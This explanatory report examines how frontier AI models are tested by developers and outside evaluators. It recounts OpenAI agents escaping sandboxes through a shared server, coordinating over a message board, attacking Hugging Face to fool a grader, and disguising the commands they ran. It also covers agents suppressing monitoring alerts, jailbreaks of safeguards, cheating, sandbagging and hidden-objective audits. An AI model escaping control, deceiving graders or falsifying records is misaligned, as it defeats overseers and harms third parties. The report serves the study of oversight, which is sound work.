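After its long-running model's failures, OpenAI paused employees' access to it. The company built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.

To check the repairs, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. An outsider might have rated one of them more severely, a failed attempt to log in to other employees' machines. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

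This is good evidence for in-house testing, because the people who saw the failures could also stop the model, retrain it and try again. But OpenAI is the only source for this account, and it didn't report how many bad actions the safeguards caught or missed. The replays also used the kinds of situation that had prompted the repairs, so they provide little evidence about how well the repairs work in new situations.

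OpenAI published the account on 20 July 2026. It announced the attack on Hugging Face the next day, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that was running with reduced safeguards during security tests.

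Anthropic has studied how quickly developers might repair faults they can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to research ten known problems, including deception, prompt injection and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes). For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and used the model's score to choose what to try next.

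The score measured how much training closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. A model that improved from 60% to 70% on a benchmark closed a quarter of the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks for each problem using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

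On all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model hoping to score higher by chance, though none of the methods the study reports came from cheating.

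These ten experiments are weak evidence that the work must happen inside a developer. They used models that anyone can download, so an outsider with a suitable chip could have run the same experiments, and the repairs worked on models that were already public.

Another test did need inside access. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's training in how to behave. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the checkpoint scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten problems, against 72% for the released model. The 65% probably overstates the agent's success, because the agent had been optimising for that same audit. It used about 2,400 examples, while published methods for other companies' models have used from 300,000 to more than a million.

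The study suggests that developers can repair known faults quickly and cheaply, whether they start early or late. But the agents need a benchmark to work towards. The long-running model spent an hour searching for a way out of its sandbox, and OpenAI had no suitable test for that behaviour until its employees had seen it.

### When does a bad result stop a release?

A company can find a fault, know how to fix it, and still release the model without the fix. OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams has given critics reason to worry about this. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, less than a year after setting it up. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote as he left that it had struggled to get enough computing power. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded another team, AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage, who was later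 the lead author of the proposal for outside audits. Some of the staff moved to other teams, so some of the work continued, but it lost leaders who could argue for it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went much further when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its safety. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500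 for each violation it proves.

Bonta said the attack was only one of 80 known incidents, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If OpenAI's staff noticed each incident at the time, the company kept testing after dozens of warnings, but if a later review uncovered most of them, the monitoring was too slow. Bonta also cited OpenAI's early October report that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

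OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Internal tests also led OpenAI to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a September 2026 Reuters report that cited the Wall Street Journal. In those tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. A company that ignored its testers would not have accepted the expense of giving up a launch so close to its date.

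But the decision came about two months after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, when another escape would have been especially embarrassing, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny. Earlier that summer, the company had released GPT-5.6 Sol although it knew that the model cheated. That may have been reasonable, since a developer can warn users about a fault and limit the damage, but a bad test result was not enough to stop the release.

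For an in-house team to stop a release reliably, the company should need the team's written approval before it releases a model. Otherwise, managers can treat an unfinished test as a pass when the launch date arrives. Anyone who overrules the team should have to give the board written reasons. The team also needs its own budget for computing power, and its head should not report to the executive in charge of the launch or earn a bonus from it. The team's authority has to cover training and internal deployment too, since the long-running model got out of its sandbox while only OpenAI's employees were using it.

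Under OpenAI's September framework, any employee can flag misaligned behaviour and ask the company to disclose it, though ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that technical staff decide whether to do so. The monitor on OpenAI's long-running model can pause a task, but the user can then let it continue. This is sensible after a false alarm, but it leaves the decision with the person who wants the task finished.

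A developer can also disband a team that has all these powers, as OpenAI disbanded two less powerful teams in 2024. This would be harder if the developer had promised its customers or a regulator not to release any model without the team's approval.

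## What have outside testers found that developers missed?

An in-house team can use its power to stop a release only if it knows something is wrong. Since 2025, outsiders have several times found serious faults in systems that a developer had already tested. Most of the well-documented cases involve OpenAI, but this doesn't mean its models are worse than its competitors'.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

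ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, browses websites and does other work on a computer for its user. OpenAI tested it in-house and brought in outside groups. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that one of them, FAR.AI, found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours. FAR.AI also criticised the product for relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and actions. An attacker who defeated the monitor might face few other safeguards.

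The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, then found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was working on during that session and to pose as the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because the product's other protections blocked them. But when the team combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It probably helped that the team included specialists in both ordinary cybersecurity and AI agents, since the attack relied on weaknesses in both the software and the AI.

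OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them. It did not publish how long CAISI's search took. CAISI had studied the product before its release but attacked it afterwards, so customers were already using it before the flaws were fixed. NIST, which houses CAISI, has endorsed OpenAI's account in general terms.

### How well do OpenAI's safeguards hold up?

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued until the release of GPT-5 that August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on nearly any forbidden request. OpenAI also ran its own tests and reports more than 5,000 hours across three testing campaigns.

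UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI fixed parts of the product, changed how it enforced its rules on users, and retrained some of the filters that detect dangerous text. One set of faults had let harmful material pass in or out without triggering the filters.

The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI attacked each new version. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account before the attacker finished. But OpenAI had switched off bans for UK AISI's testers, who could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. Some of the faults they found would have been much harder for a criminal to find without these advantages.

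The tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 were less reassuring. Before the release, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It also replayed real conversations, with users' identities removed, to estimate how often the new model would produce forbidden material. These are good ways to learn about ordinary use, which rarely includes hours of trying to defeat a filter.

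UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop the attack pattern that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the attack also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response. UK AISI could not confirm that the final version worked, because OpenAI gave it a version that was set up incorrectly.

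OpenAI released the model anyway. It said other outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. The objection is fair, though Transformer acknowledged that the safeguards might be sound and that OpenAI can still ban suspicious users. A repeat test by UK AISI would have resolved much of the doubt, and a configuration error seems a poor reason to go without one.

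UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, according to a summary of the system card by Penligent, a security company. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

### When competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own behaviour tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

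A competitor has its own tests, which the developer may never have thought of. It also has a commercial reason to publicise faults, although in this exercise each company knew that the other would be publishing too. The models were already on sale, so the exercise could not stop a bad release. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released that same month, did better on several of the problems, but given the timing, Anthropic's findings probably contributed little to the improvement.

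### One evaluator, four companies

The next case involved the models that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that make them. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. They also gave METR non-public information, such as how they used the models in their own work. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary, explains that METR looked for means, motive and opportunity. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish.

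METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents that run by themselves without people knowing. METR did not claim that this had happened, but it found that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks, and it documented dozens of incidents across the companies.

METR could show that agents misbehaved at several companies, so the cause was unlikely to be one company's mistake. Each company could have studied its own agents, and some had, but none could have compared them with other companies' agents, because no developer would let a competitor read its internal models' reasoning.

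### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months later, agents at OpenAI did something close to what METR had described. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked.

OpenAI switched off some safeguards, as capability testers usually do. It ran each agent in a separate sandbox to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. But all the agents shared a server that supplied approved software, and they learned to use it to send each other messages and get out of their sandboxes.

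OpenAI set out the sequence of events in a technical report that August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file | Apparently nothing |
| 26 May | Agents used the server to reach the internet | A team at OpenAI saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet use |
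| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights on the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and decided not to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents crashed the server | Staff found the break-in, then rebuilt the server and closed the routes they knew about |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, and agents were back on the internet within about a day | OpenAI did not notice |
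| 11–13 July | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 20 July | | OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its network and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

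Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began, and Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly four days earlier. The alert on 19 July was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found some of Hugging Face's login credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised that they were investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the story.

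### Could OpenAI have prevented it?

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a quicker response, but it describes the incident as a rare combination of events.

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI had most of the information it needed, but the people who held it did not put it together. The staff who handled that alert knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the wider network. But when the server crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

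OpenAI also had a suitable monitor that it wasn't using. Not For Private Gain quotes the company's admission that its chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI has since extended them to its training runs and evaluations of frontier models, and claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

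That would have achieved little if the team had again let the test continue. To address this, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The company also tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and shut down the research model and others derived from it.

The test itself contributed to the attack, because an agent with a strong tendency to persist has little left to try on an impossible task except cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

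### What METR and Redwood added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

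METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. It estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. One agent assigned jobs to many others. Some agents recruited others to run risky experiments, choosing recruits that were nearly out of time. These experiments could ruin the recruits' chances of passing but might teach the group something. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but most of those on the board joined in anyway.

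The investigators also reached a different conclusion about why the agents did it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI's technical report likewise describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. According to METR, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the flags. But they believed the grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated to get a flag, so they looked for a way to fool it.

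The agents attacked a company to get around this check, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's grader did not perform it. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed.

What OpenAI should fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were looking for answers, keeping the answers off the internet would remove their reason to attack. But if they were trying to fool the grader, they would still have had a reason to attack anyone who might know how it worked. Removing the impossible tasks would help in either case.

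METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if OpenAI was referring to different logs, but neither report resolves the question. The question matters because investigators depend on these records to find out what an agent did.

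Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR says the review period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The missed warnings in May and OpenAI's handling of the incident were out of scope, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them, which, to the company's credit, is unflattering.

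The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for this kind of inquiry in July. Only OpenAI investigated the training. It found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at LessWrong, a discussion site, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and asked for the kind of access that investigators of US air crashes get.

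METR acknowledges another weakness. Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied to protect those agents but could not rule it out.

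### Why these cases can't give a rate

The published cases can't show what share of serious faults only outsiders find, because people chose which cases to publish. OpenAI had good reason to publicize the two flaws CAISI found, since it had fixed them in a day. A company has less reason to write about a flaw that took six months to fix, and good reason to keep quiet about one it still hasn't fixed.

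Developers also rarely publish the faults their own staff find and fix before anyone else sees the model. OpenAI says in its technical report that it has patched the vast majority of the ways of cheating it has observed in its models, but not how many there were. If its staff fixed 500 faults in GPT-5.5 before UK AISI found one, outside testing was a useful last check, but if they fixed only five, outside testing found a much larger share of the faults.

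An outside test that finds no problems is also hard to interpret. FAR.AI found little in ChatGPT Agent, and CAISI later found two serious flaws. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release but got four, according to NPR. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If testers find nothing in four days, the model might be safe, or they might have run out of time.

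Developers could get a rough answer by having two teams test the same version without sharing their results. Suppose the in-house team finds 40 faults, the outsiders find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsiders then found a quarter of the in-house team's faults. If they also found about a quarter of all the faults, there are about 80 in total, and both teams missed 30 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will find the faults that are easy to spot. Even so, this estimate would be better evidence of the value of outside testing than another success story.

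### Limits that affect everyone

Some problems with evaluation affect both outside testers and the developer's own, so using outsiders doesn't fix them. For example, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. An outsider's test may be less familiar to the model than the developer's, but the model may still recognise it as a test.

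Test results also often don't carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure a test is informative beyond the specific setting in which it took place. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can vary.

GPT-5.6 illustrates her point. Shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reported that its models could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. This may have been true of one agent working alone. But in July, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol could use discoveries shared by hundreds of other agents, and one copy repeated an attack on Hugging Face that another agent had worked out. A test of isolated agents could not have measured what agents can do when they share discoveries.

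Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that breaks into such a network might fail against a real company's network.

The setting also affects how models behave. After the July attack, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to attack the systems around them fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI presents this as reassurance about its products, but it is less reassuring about the company's research, which often uses models without those protections.

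Tests can still provide useful evidence. Mallen told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat to pursue a long-term goal beyond their current task. The transcripts from July partly support him. In every case METR saw, agents that thought about altering their records wanted to fool the automated grader, not people. But some of them gave up their own chance of passing to help other agents cheat, which is hard to explain if an agent cares only about its own task.

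## How much does a tester's access decide what it can find?

A tester's access determines which claims it can check. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face could read the agents' reasoning and interview OpenAI's staff. But *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the researchers could not query the main model involved. They also had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. They could establish what the agents had done, but they couldn't test whether the model would do it again under different instructions.

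### Seven kinds of access

Anyone who buys the public product can test whether its safeguards stop a particular attack. But a refusal reveals little about the model's abilities, because a model may refuse a task whether or not it can do it. Developers also limit how many requests a customer can send, so a tester may get too few results to draw a firm conclusion.

A tester who has a version of the model without safeguards can check the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack.

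A model's written reasoning, or reasoning trace, helps a tester check whether a low score reflects low ability. A model that can't solve a problem and a model that has decided to fail may give the same wrong answer, but the second model's reasoning may reveal the decision. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' traces since GPT-5. This check works only while models write their plans down, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that future systems may not need to.

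Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call all of this black-box access when it comes before release, because the tester sees only the text going in and coming out. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own examples. White-box access lets testers see and alter all of the model's internal calculations. A tester who can train the model can check whether a dangerous ability is absent or only dormant, since further training can bring out a dormant one. This is especially important for models that people can download or customise, because an attacker could do the same training.

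Testers with access to the training data can also check a developer's claims about what it contains. If a developer says it removed dangerous biology from the data, testers can search for anything the filters missed. They could not confirm the removal just by talking to the model.

With records of internal use, outsiders could check OpenAI's figure for how often GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in employees' coding tasks. They could also see whether the company is running a riskier model than the one it gave the testers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of treating an audit of a company's best-behaved system as an audit of the whole company.

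Finally, interviews with staff help a tester check whether a company follows its own rules. A policy may require a safety team's approval before a release, and the people involved can say whether the company followed it when a test ran late. Interviews and follow-up questions can also uncover honest mistakes. In 2025, METR's questions about an Anthropic report helped the company notice miscommunications among its staff about whether its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

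Developers can grant these kinds of access in any combination, and how useful each is depends partly on how much time testers get. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A team with so little time would struggle to use a model's internals well, even if the developer offered access to them.

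### The hidden-objective experiment

Researchers can study the value of access by planting a fault in a model and asking people with different levels of access to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the objective of reward hacking (earning high scores through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly), then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing its objective.

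*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found what they were looking for. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) succeeded. The team that could only send the model messages and read its replies failed.

This suggests that deeper access helps, but the experiment was small. Only one team was limited to messages, so its failure could partly reflect its skill or luck. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

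Human teams can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so a follow-up used AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. A search engine for the training data was key to winning, as were interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something an investigator can read. In one example, an agent used the interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

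The percentages may overstate how well the agents perform, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing them. But the finding about tools supports the idea that the team limited to messages lacked something important.

### When seeing inside doesn't help

AuditBench is a larger test of the same kind. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered the user, while others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained them all not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

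With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool had a second model write a wide variety of prompts, which the agent rarely did well by itself. This tool raised the success rate to 58% without using the tested model's internals.

Tools that read or altered the internals had mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, they lowered it by about four percentage points. Sometimes the agent had good evidence but failed to understand it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool picked up activity related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

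The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a skilled person might have made better use of the same evidence. The agent also had no tool for searching the training data, which had been very useful in Anthropic's experiment. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that methods using only a model's text outperformed methods that read its internals, though both helped.

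Taylor and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied models that hide their abilities. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team tried to identify which ones. The testers misjudged most of the models even though they could examine the models' internals. They did slightly better once they could also train the models, but training sometimes improved the honest models too, which made those models look suspicious.

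Goyal and colleagues measured how far testers could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied all three resources. The answer depended on the question:

- To measure whether a simple model treated two groups differently, the auditors needed more queries and computing power. Seeing inside the model barely helped, because the difference was already visible in its answers.
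- In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, however many queries they made. Those who saw the internals did better, though still far from perfectly.
- Auditors who had to spot lies by large language models did well with either more data or more access, and best with both.

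For the lies, the researchers scored each auditor by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 50%. The auditors averaged 90% with 3,000 example conversations but no view of the model's inner layers. They averaged 92% with only 100 examples and a view of one layer, and 98% with 3,000 examples and a view of one layer.

On average, nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. If this also holds for frontier models, a developer that wants to protect its secrets could share only that layer and still give testers most of what they need. But one of the four language models, Mistral, did not fit this pattern, and testers might not know in advance whether another model would.

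The auditors had a bigger problem with kinds of lie they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 99% to 67%, and for some kinds of lie, more access made the results worse. They had probably learned to recognise one way of lying instead of lying in general, and a tester with complete access to a model could make the same mistake.

### How realistic is a planted fault?

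The language-model experiments all relied on faults that researchers had created or prompted, because researchers can only score testers if they know the right answer. Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Researchers can also describe a planted fault in a sentence, so it is clear when someone has found it. Nobody had written such a description in advance for the notes in which GPT-5.6 Sol told its next instance to hide mistakes.

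In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it, and their reasoning traces showed no sign of it. This is a good imitation of a developer that sets out to deceive its testers. A model that learned to underperform by accident might reveal its plans in its reasoning traces, although it might also adapt when testers came close to detecting it.

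In most of these games, the testers also know that something is wrong and keep looking until they find it. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, and a false accusation can delay a harmless product. Only the game run by Taylor and colleagues included honest models to catch testers who were too suspicious, which is one reason its results were much worse.

Some evidence suggests that the methods also work on real faults. An Anthropic agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also helped the company examine Claude Opus 4 before its release, and it found unusual behaviour that nobody had planted. But nobody knows how many real faults that model had, so nobody can say what share the agent found. The experiments are better evidence about which tools help than about how many faults an audit would catch.

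### How access developed from 2023 to 2025

In early 2023, METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude. It later clarified that these were informal pilots and research collaborations, not audits as some people had called them. METR worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it had found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release the models. METR couldn't train GPT-4 further and never saw the final version, whose improvements, such as a longer context, might have changed the results.

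In early 2024, developers still rarely gave outsiders early access to test for dangerous abilities. Google did more than most, giving several outside groups a February version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for a number of weeks and letting them switch off the safety filters.

According to Brundage and colleagues, only a few evaluators had early or privileged access by December 2025. Some government institutes had also seen reasoning traces and internal documents, but access to models' internals remained very limited. Most assessments were still one-offs, and developers often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back.

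METR's review of an Anthropic report that year went deeper than any of its earlier evaluations. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotaging the company's work. METR read the unredacted report, asked follow-up questions in writing and interviewed employees. It also learned how much more computing power Anthropic had used for its newer models, which mattered because the company's argument depended on those models being similar enough to earlier ones. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it had assessed the company's argument instead of building its own, and it had to take many of the company's claims on trust.

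### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers distinguish a review like METR's from a more thorough one. They count METR's review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with reasoning traces and the option to switch off filters; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety practices | Abilities that need more skilled testing; anything the company hides |
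| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals; samples of logs and training data; records of computing power; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals and training data; any relevant decision or employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
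| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The proposal makes AAL-1 the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and the higher levels perhaps in 2027, if investment began soon.

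The scale makes it harder for a company to pass off a three-week test of one model as proof that the whole company is safe. It also shows how much even a good audit depends on trust, since below AAL-3 the auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

A single number can still be misleading, because a project may be strong in one respect and weak in another. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had transcripts and staff interviews similar to those at AAL-2, but it spent only six days at OpenAI, less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1. The level also doesn't measure how well the auditors used what they had. The testers who misjudged most of the models in Taylor and colleagues' experiment had better access to them than most evaluators get to a frontier model.

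### What testers need to report

Readers can judge a test only if the testers describe what they had to work with. In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to name the model, its settings, the tools it could use and the safeguards that were on. It also asks them to describe the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its work and retry after a mistake. The harness can affect the results. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long hacking tests when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model didn't lose track of it.

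The right harness depends on what the test is meant to show. To find the most a model can do, testers should use the strongest realistic setup. To compare two models, they should generally keep the setup the same, even if this understates what one of them could do. To test safeguards, they should work with the same resources as the attacker they have in mind.

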